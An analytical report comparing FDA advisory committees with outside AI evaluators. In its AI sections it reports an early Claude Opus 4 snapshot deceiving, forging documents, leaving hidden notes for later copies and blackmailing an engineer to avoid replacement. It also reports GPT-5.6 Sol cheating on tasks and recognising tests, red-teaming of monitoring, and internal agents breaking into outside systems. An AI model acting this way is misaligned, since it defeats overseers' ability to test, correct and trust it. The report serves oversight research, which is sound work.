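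The ten include eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, flibanserin for low sexual desire in women, selinexor, olaparib and the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In six cases, the advisers' main objections concerned safety and efficacy. In three, they doubted that an improvement in an indirect measure, such as a laboratory result, would lead to a benefit patients could feel. Daval and colleagues' later study counts 20 approvals after a no vote instead of ten, probably because it also includes new forms and combinations of old medicines.

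The study included only approved drugs, so it leaves out every drug that the FDA refused, whether or not the advisers had favored it. Its figure of 104 out of 114, or 91%, is therefore not another agreement rate. The study gives clearer evidence of the fall in consultation, from 55% of approved drugs in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Public Citizen, a consumer group, put the share at 59% in 2011. Committee votes on first approvals fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021.

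The FDA therefore followed its committees' advice about as often as before but consulted them far less. Daval and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Meetings take a lot of time and money, and the agency may have come to rely more on its own reviewers or on experts from industry. The pandemic disrupted its work, but that is a weak explanation, since the FDA held meetings online. The agency may also have stopped asking when it expected a committee to disagree with it. If that had been the main reason, the FDA should have agreed with a larger share of the remaining votes as it consulted less, but the rate of agreement did not rise between 2010 and 2021. This is only mild evidence against that explanation, because the agency could also have stopped asking about easy cases, which would have lowered the rate.

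Some of the FDA's decisions not to consult its advisers look awkward. In 2021 its vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised it without consulting them again. An agreement rate leaves out that decision because there was no second vote to compare it with.

Congress has mildly restricted this freedom. According to Public Citizen, the FDA must either consult a committee before approving a drug with a new active ingredient or summarise in writing why it did not. The agency has tended to give broad explanations, and *Unwanted advice?* recommends that it publish specific criteria for referral. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the FDA departed from its usual practice when it didn't consult a committee about a given drug. Similarly, a figure for how often an AI developer followed its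 evaluators' recommendations would mean little without the share of its releases on which it had asked for a recommendation.

The FDA can also ask a committee for advice without asking for a vote. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen newsletter, reports that Robert Califf, who was commissioner until early 2025, told an industry meeting in 2023 that the purpose of a committee was not to produce "gladiator votes". Califf thought that career officials should decide on approval and that the useful advice came from the discussion. He had a point, because a yes-or-no vote leaves out a lot. But without a vote, it is much harder to show that a regulator ignored the advice.

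### Committees in 2025 and 2026

Consultation fell much further after the change of administration in January 2025. The FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds that year, down from 38 in 2024 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In September George Tidmarsh, then the head of drug review, said that the agency wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. He said the meetings were a great deal of work and had become redundant because the FDA now published its refusal letters, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a committee can affect the agency's decision, whereas a refusal letter explains it afterward.

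Staff cuts and leadership turnover also contributed to the decline in meetings. In April 2025 the health department dismissed most of the staff who knew how to organise them, and the FDA's drug centre went through five directors in a year. Marty Makary, who was commissioner during the decline, had earlier criticised the agency for skipping committees. When it authorised COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine advisers, he called the decision "a slap in the face to science".

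With so few votes, it is hard to say whether the FDA also became less willing to follow them. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven votes in 2025 and found that the agency had gone against three (43%), compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. The FDA approved two cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after committees voted against them, and refused another company's product after a committee voted for it. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16%, three or more disagreements in seven votes would still happen about 9% of the time.

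On 30 April 2026 the FDA held its first advisory committee meeting on a drug application in nine months, and after Makary left, the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, decided to restore the committees' routine use, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026). *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that in June a committee unanimously supported a vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier in the year. Three other cases from 2026 show how much a single entry in an agreement count can leave out.

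The April meeting considered camizestrant, a breast cancer drug from AstraZeneca. The company proposed switching patients to it when a blood test found a particular mutation, before scans showed the cancer growing. The advisers voted 6 to 3 against, mainly because nobody had shown that switching early helped patients live longer. The FDA then delayed its decision so it could study analyses that arrived after the vote (Fierce Pharma, *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*). It approved the drug on 4 September (Caffrey 2026, *FDA Approves Camizestrant for ER+, HER2– mBC With ESR1 Mutations*). Any count will include this as a disagreement, but whether the FDA overruled its advisers depends on how much the extra analyses added. Even the one-year window, which screens out most late evidence, would not settle that.

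Deramiocel, a cell therapy from Capricor for heart disease in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, will count as a case in which the FDA agreed with its advisers. The FDA cancelled a committee meeting on the therapy in 2025 and refused it that July. When advisers met a year later, with a new trial to consider, they voted 9 to 3 that the evidence was insufficient. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, reports that they worried the result depended on how the company had treated data from a few patients. In November the FDA refused the therapy again, but it cited "serious data integrity violations", according to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. If the agency would have refused on that ground whatever the committee thought, the vote did not affect the decision, even though the two agree.

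RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, is the best candidate for a case in which a committee influenced the FDA's decision. The FDA had refused it twice, in July 2025 and April 2026, because every patient in the trial received RP1 together with an established drug and the agency could not tell which of them had worked. These refusals put the agency's view before the vote on record, which is rare. FDA reviewers told the committee that 15.7% of patients had responded on a cautious analysis, while the company claimed 33.6%. The advisers accepted many of the agency's criticisms but voted 10 to 3 in the drug's favour because of the lack of alternatives, the patients' testimony and a larger trial already under way. A week later the FDA approved RP1 and put the response rate at 24.2%. Rao concludes that the committee and the patients appear to have changed the agency's mind.

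That may well be right, but other things had changed too. The previous leadership had issued the refusals, and the new leaders had chosen to call the meeting. BioPharma Dive adds that the White House had reportedly intervened on the company's behalf. If the agency already wanted to reverse itself, the 10–3 vote would have helped it justify doing so.

The revival may not last. For the past two years, the FDA's use of committees has depended heavily on who was in charge, and on 1 December 2026 Gardner (2026) reported another change of leadership in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

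### Whether following the advice led to better decisions

To tell whether the FDA makes better decisions when it follows its committees' advice, researchers would need to know what happened to patients as well as how the committees voted and what the agency decided. Little research has examined this. Ten of the fifteen studies in Forrest and colleagues' review used the speed of approval as their main outcome, and none compared the later safety of drugs approved with and against a committee's advice.

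The closest evidence is a 2012 study of review deadlines by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, which Forrest and colleagues summarise. Since 1992 the FDA has worked to target dates for its reviews, and approvals bunch up just before them. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety alerts, withdrawals or "black-box" warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. The finding is not direct evidence about committees, but it does show that the way an agency reaches a decision can have a detectable effect on safety years afterwards.

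A similar study of committee advice would have very few cases to work with. *Unwanted advice?* found that over twelve years the FDA approved ten drugs after a no vote and 104 after a yes vote. Suppose 20% of the drugs with a yes vote later needed a serious new warning, and the drugs with a no vote were no more dangerous. There would still be about a 12% chance that four or more of the ten needed such a warning. Even twice the rate of warnings would therefore be weak evidence that the advisers had been right. The comparison might also be unfair, because the FDA may be most willing to approve drugs against advice when patients are very ill and have no alternative, and doctors accept more risk from drugs for such patients.

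Refusals are even harder to judge, because a drug that never reaches the market has no later safety record. The 29 products that the FDA first refused after a yes vote and then approved don't necessarily show that the advisers were right. Some of those companies may have had to run another trial or fix a real fault first, in which case the FDA was right both to refuse and to approve.

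## What AI evaluators have advised and what developers did

The evaluator Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released the finished model anyway, and published the advice in May 2025. This is the clearest case of an evaluator advising a developer against deployment, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives enough detail to trace what happened between the advice and the release.

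### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo because its own tests might have missed some kinds of sabotage and deception. Apollo put the snapshot in invented situations where deception would help it reach a goal. In most of the tests, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives at the start of a session) included an instruction to pursue the goal "at any cost".

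The snapshot deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It took more initiative than earlier models when it schemed and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. It forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. It was less skilled than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo concluded that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often.

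Apollo gave this advice even though its estimate of catastrophic risk was fairly reassuring. It seems to have thought that such a deceptive model was unfit for use even if it was too weak to do great harm. Another evaluator could have accepted the same results and risk estimate but advised a limited release.

Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and it called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning. However, it objected that the scenarios were artificial and that none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, honest assistant. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other training changes. Early snapshots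 had almost always followed instructions to deceive an app's users, for example by selling them sham medical products. The final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Its own similar scenarios led it to believe that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. That may well have been true, but some troubling behaviour remained. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model could either blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values, more often than earlier models did. Anthropic judged that such extreme behaviour was rare, hard to provoke and not a major new risk.

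Apollo's advice was out of date by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had retrained the model and had new test results. Anthropic did follow the advice in the narrowest sense, since it did not release the snapshot that Apollo had tested, but it gave up little by doing so because an early snapshot is not normally a candidate for release. It would also be misleading to say that Anthropic overruled Apollo, because overruling advice means deciding against it on substantially the evidence the adviser had. The FDA's approval of camizestrant was arguably a similar case, since the agency studied analyses that arrived after its committee's vote. But the FDA was judging someone else's product, whereas Anthropic produced the new evidence about its own model and was the only judge of it.

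It is harder to tell whether Anthropic followed the advice against internal deployment. Anthropic mentions that people inside and outside the company tried Claude Opus 4 before release, but in its account of Apollo's tests it doesn't say whether staff used the snapshot Apollo had warned about.

It is also unclear how much influence the advice had, because the system card does not record what Anthropic planned to do before it heard from Apollo. If Anthropic's staff had already seen the same behaviour, Apollo told them little new, and they would probably have fixed the problem anyway. Apollo's report may still have made the fix more urgent, or made it harder for anyone at the company to argue for launching without it.

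A retest would have been valuable. Suppose Anthropic was 90% confident that its changes had worked, and Apollo had the same error rates as the evaluator in the earlier example, which objected to 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If Apollo had tested the final model and found nothing wrong, the chance that the problem remained would have fallen from 10% to about 2.4%. If Apollo had objected again, it would have risen to about 47%. The release threshold in that example was about 9%, so the retest would have determined whether to release the model. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a second opinion is most valuable after a fix, when the developer has an obvious reason to believe the fix has worked. The FDA's experience is encouraging, since all six drugs that lost a first committee vote and got a second vote won the second.

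Anthropic's formal rules also barely covered findings like Apollo's. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required tests of a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to hack and to act autonomously. An internal team reported on these tests, a second internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and another senior officer then decided what safeguards the model needed. Apollo's objection concerned the model's willingness to deceive, which Anthropic covered in a separate assessment that it was trying for the first time.

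### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's published advice to Anthropic has mostly consisted of reviews of the company's risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR can find the reasoning weak without saying that Anthropic should withdraw anything.

METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage. It had read an unredacted draft of the report and asked staff further questions. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that the model could not reliably conceal what it was doing on complex tasks. METR thought the model could in theory act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could catch, though it considered this unlikely.

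METR's review led Anthropic to change the document. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described some of the material it had removed from the document. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. But both models had been on sale for months when the review appeared in October 2025, so it could not have affected their release.

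The next review, in March 2026, dealt with the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) first reviewed Anthropic's report as it stood on 11 February and then a revised version dated 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version, and Anthropic shared an unredacted copy of its report and other materials for it. METR thought the evidence was generally clear but that the report needed more analysis in places.

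METR was much more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little catastrophic risk through the automation of AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited the organization's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also said the argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. Anthropic responded by preparing a revision.

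This is closer to an adverse recommendation than anything else in the reviews, and it led to a better document. By then Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover. If an evaluator takes months to find a flaw in a safety argument, the developer may already have moved on to a model for which nobody has yet made that argument.

### The August 2026 report and the factor of two

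METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic was over a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce even greater acceleration.

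In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

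Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader of the public report would reasonably have thought that the threshold was some way off. An outside reader can catch this kind of problem without running new tests. An adviser who reviews the developer's own evidence usually adds very little, but here METR described the same evidence to the public differently, and it had no product whose launch might depend on the description.

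METR did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. It thought this plausible for the models of mid-July, but Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' later findings and thought that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. The two views are compatible, since the later work covered another three months. Still, one evaluator's staff can reach different conclusions, and a single recommendation from the organisation would not show this.

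That later work was a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They examined performance data for released and unreleased models, staffing, computing use and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

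With a range that wide, no measurement could show whether Anthropic had passed the threshold of two. The policy left Anthropic to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's work either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Another METR team reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. They describe their review as relatively lightweight,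 and they based it only on the company's internal version of the report.

Anthropic then changed its position on the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe the risks to its business in its securities filings. In the original filing, on 26 October, it stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amendment on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it filed a second amendment saying that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

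METR could plausibly have influenced Anthropic's change of mind, but the evidence for this is no better than the evidence that a committee changed the FDA's mind about RP1. Three days before METR published, Anthropic announced that the threshold might be close. However, Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it must have seen a version before publication. The August risk report also records what Anthropic had said before the study, and most cases have no such record. But Anthropic's models improved between August and November, and the company might have changed its mind without outside help.

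Meeting the threshold did not stop a release either. Zinner describes what Anthropic plans to do at that point, including recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. On 10 November Anthropic was still evaluating the implications. When an evaluator persuades a developer that it has met a threshold, the effect depends on what the developer plans to do at that point.

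### What the safety frameworks promise

None of the three leading developers' frameworks guarantees that an outside evaluator will test a given model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, quotes their wording. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's framework promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible".

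The developer decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it could run every test on a major new model itself and stay within the wording, perhaps because the launch was urgent or the outside specialists were busy. The wording also doesn't specify which version the evaluators get, how long they have it, or what they may see. It doesn't commit the developer to wait for the results or to send the model back after a fix, the step missing in the Claude Opus 4 case.

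Some flexibility is sensible because a small update to an existing model may not justify weeks of outside work, and there may be no competent evaluator for an unfamiliar danger. But a framework could allow for these cases and still name the kinds of release that always need an outside test. Rules set outside the companies are already somewhat firmer. As Charnock and colleagues note, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models.

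Large developers often invite evaluators in. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three concerned DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without permission because anyone can download them. To test a closed model before release, an evaluator needs the developer's invitation, and the developer can decide how much of the model and the company to show.

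### Why the advice may be unreliable

Time is the most obvious constraint. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This was a reasonable use of the time, and METR called its assessment preliminary. But an evaluator that starts from the developer's numbers will tend to repeat any mistakes in them, so its agreement with the developer is weaker evidence than it looks.

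More time does not help if the measurements are unstable. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had fairly generous access for such a test, including the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails and the model's unedited chain of thought. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, its usual measure of how long a task a model can manage. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow, so the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

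| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. There are arguments for each number. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task honestly, but it may be able to. Skill at finding loopholes is also a dangerous ability in itself.

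METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR's own main measurement had failed, and the conclusion relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the assumption that the new model was not a sharp break from the long-term trend in AI progress. That may have been the best available judgement, but someone who read only the conclusion would give it more weight than it deserved.

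Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, Anthropic searched 414 simulated conversations with Claude Opus 4 for signs of such recognition and reported five in which the model seemed to notice that the situation was not real. A year later, METR saw substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation itself. These observations come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend, but the problem clearly persisted.

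This weakens favourable advice far more than adverse advice, because misbehaviour is still real evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the model may have recognised the test. In the earlier example, the evaluator passed only 20% of unsafe models, and its approval reduced a 5% chance of danger to 1.2%. Suppose many unsafe models now recognise the tests and behave well, so the evaluator passes 70% of them. Its approval then reduces the chance only to 3.9%. An objection still raises it to about 14%, above the 9% threshold, so the developer should act on the objection.

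METR made a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol that is easy to misread. It found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected the incidents and told METR about them, which suggested that it would notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since training might have taught them to hide. A clean result could then mean that the developer had solved the problem or that it could no longer see it. METR thought that ordinary tests before release could not distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. (It also warned the public against treating its evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI had the right to approve the text.)

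### What embedded assessments add

In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues argue that this lets evaluators examine things they can't see by prompting a model from outside. For example, whether the company's monitoring catches a misbehaving agent depends on which activity it records and how staff respond to alarms. Evaluators on site can also ask the engineer responsible about a surprising result. The company may be more willing to show them sensitive material, because the material never has to leave the building.

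METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. A staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. An evaluator with ordinary access to the model would have had little chance of finding them, so this is good evidence that embedded work can reduce the blind spots evaluators share with developers.

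The second assessment was less satisfactory because the investigators had too little access and too few people. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's internal agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

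Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously and to cover the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models remain aligned. Evaluators would see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to justify refusing them anything else. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment would let evaluators check whether a fix still worked as the model changed. If Apollo had had a team inside Anthropic in 2025, it could have rerun its tests on each new snapshot of Claude Opus 4, including the last.

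Deeper access can also make an evaluator's findings harder for the public to check, as METR's work at Anthropic illustrates. In 2025 METR saw a limited set of private material, and Anthropic's redactions were small. In 2026 it saw far more, and Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A better-informed evaluator may rely more on commercial secrets, so the public has to take more of its reasoning on trust. The developer can read the full version. Embedded assessment could therefore give the developer good reason to put more weight on an evaluator's advice while leaving outsiders less able to tell whether it has done so.

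The arrangement still depends heavily on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives have publicly committed to it, but a company can narrow a commitment that it made alone. The arrangement also has drawbacks for the company, because visitors may come across trade secrets or evidence of wrongdoing, and staff have to spend time answering their questions. A developer in a close race might reasonably want to limit the arrangement just when an outside check would be most valuable.

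Embedded assessment also doesn't answer whether a particular model should be released, the question Apollo answered in 2025. The reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would contain findings and recommendations mainly about how a company manages the risks of using AI internally. They also propose that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and later report on its progress. If some of those recommendations concerned deployment, researchers could begin to compare evaluators' advice with developers' decisions, as they have done for the FDA.

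## Conflicts of interest and who chooses the adviser

An adviser has a conflict of interest when something other than the evidence gives them a reason to prefer one answer. The conflict is financial if the adviser could gain or lose money, for example through shares, consulting fees or the hope of more work. It is social if the adviser would be judging friends, former colleagues or a spouse's employer. It is ideological if the adviser is committed to a cause or worldview that leads them to favour one answer before seeing the evidence. Ideological conflicts are the hardest to identify, because nearly everyone who knows a subject well has strong opinions about it.

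A developer can also shape the advice by choosing the evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose it can approach three evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated, each with the error rates used earlier (they object to 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones). Each has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, but the chance that at least one will pass it is 49%. If the developer publishes only a favourable report, a reader who initially put the chance that the model is unsafe at 5% and takes the report at face value will lower that estimate to 1.2%, while a reader who knew about the other two evaluators would lower it only to 2.5%.

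### Financial ties on the FDA's committees

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, by Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 through 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter disclosed a financial conflict. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Some kinds of conflict were weakly related to how people voted. Excluding the conflicted voters would have made most of the analysed votes less favourable to the drug, but it would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

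A larger study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), found a clearer bias among members with financial ties only to the sponsor. It analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 drug committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted for the sponsor's drug about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor and about 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and no other company. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias, perhaps because their interests conflicted with one another.

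These two results are compatible, because one vote rarely decides the outcome. In a committee of 13 whose members vote independently, each with a 52% chance of voting yes, replacing one member with someone who has a 63% chance of voting yes can change the outcome only if the other twelve split evenly. That happens about 22% of the time, so the chance of a favourable recommendation rises by about 2.5 percentage points. On a real committee the effect is usually smaller, because members see the same evidence and tend to vote the same way.

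Removing the conflicted members would therefore probably have changed few recommendations, if any. But Lurie and colleagues could only delete votes after the fact. During the discussion, a respected member with a tie to the sponsor may have persuaded others, whose votes were still counted. The finding is also limited to large committees. An AI developer may rely on a single evaluator for a given risk, with no other votes to dilute any bias.

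Disclosure rules can also miss money that arrives later. In *Hidden conflicts?* (2018), an investigation for *Science*, Charles Piller looked at 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs the agency went on to approve. Forty later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or competitors. This doesn't show that anyone sold a vote, since companies want to work with leading specialists anyway. But an adviser may expect such work and still have nothing to disclose at the meeting.

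Speakers in the public part of a meeting often have ties too. Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad (2016) studied about 100 speakers at meetings of the FDA's cancer drug committee between 2009 and 2014. About 30% reported financial ties to the drug's maker, and a large majority of all speakers supported approval. The practical effect may be small, since Zhang and colleagues found no link between what speakers said and whether the FDA disagreed with its committee.

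### Members chosen for a single meeting

The FDA appoints some committee members for several years and adds others for particular meetings. If the agency wanted a particular answer, the easiest way to seek it would be through its choice of temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compares the two groups across 88 meetings on drugs. Temporary members held half the seats. A majority of temporary members agreed with the FDA's later action in 87.5% of meetings, and a majority of permanent members did in 80.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.22).

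The meetings where the two groups differed are more informative. At 18 meetings, the FDA's action matched only one group's vote, the temporary members' at 12 and the permanent members' at six. If each group had been equally likely to match, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time. At seven of the 12 meetings where the temporary members' vote matched, the permanent members had opposed a drug that the FDA later approved.

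We would expect that result if the agency had picked sympathetic people, but also if it had picked people who knew the disease better. The researchers could not account for differences in expertise and did not examine financial ties. When temporary members disagreed with the FDA, they favoured putting the product on the market or keeping it there in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for permanent members. So the FDA was usually stricter than the temporary members it disagreed with, and any errors those members made tended to favour the companies.

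### Replacing the advisers

A decision-maker can go further and replace an entire committee. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and began appointing replacements, some of them prominent critics of vaccines or of pandemic policy. He cited conflicts of interest as one reason for the dismissals. Two months later, however, Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, and colleagues reported that the share of ACIP members disclosing financial conflicts had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

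In December 2025 the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that every newborn receive the hepatitis B vaccine. The CDC adopted the change for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. A count of agreements would include this as a case of an agency following its expert advisers, even though the secretary who oversees the agency had appointed every adviser within the previous six months. A decision-maker that picks advisers for their known views learns almost nothing from their advice, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

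The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued over the changes to the committee and the vaccine schedule. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports that they won a preliminary injunction in March. The judge blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving, and the government appealed. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 6 October, a government lawyer argued that the committee could not meet because the judge might also block any new appointees. The appeal judges had doubts about the order, and one could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

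There was a respectable argument for removing any member with a serious conflict, but removing everyone at once let one official choose the whole committee. The dispute then left the country without a working committee for months. Still, the replacement happened in public, the votes are on record, and opponents could go to court. By contrast, an AI developer that tires of an evaluator can invite someone else to test the next model without dismissing anyone, and outsiders may never learn why.

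### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says the evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, assess the models' alignment and test safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

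*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. In October, Anthropic added that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

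Accenture has some protection because its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so losing the evaluation contract would barely affect its finances. The greater worry is that Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and a finding that Claude was unsafe could damage a product that its own consultants recommend. The accounting industry had a similar problem, and after the collapse of Enron, Congress barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

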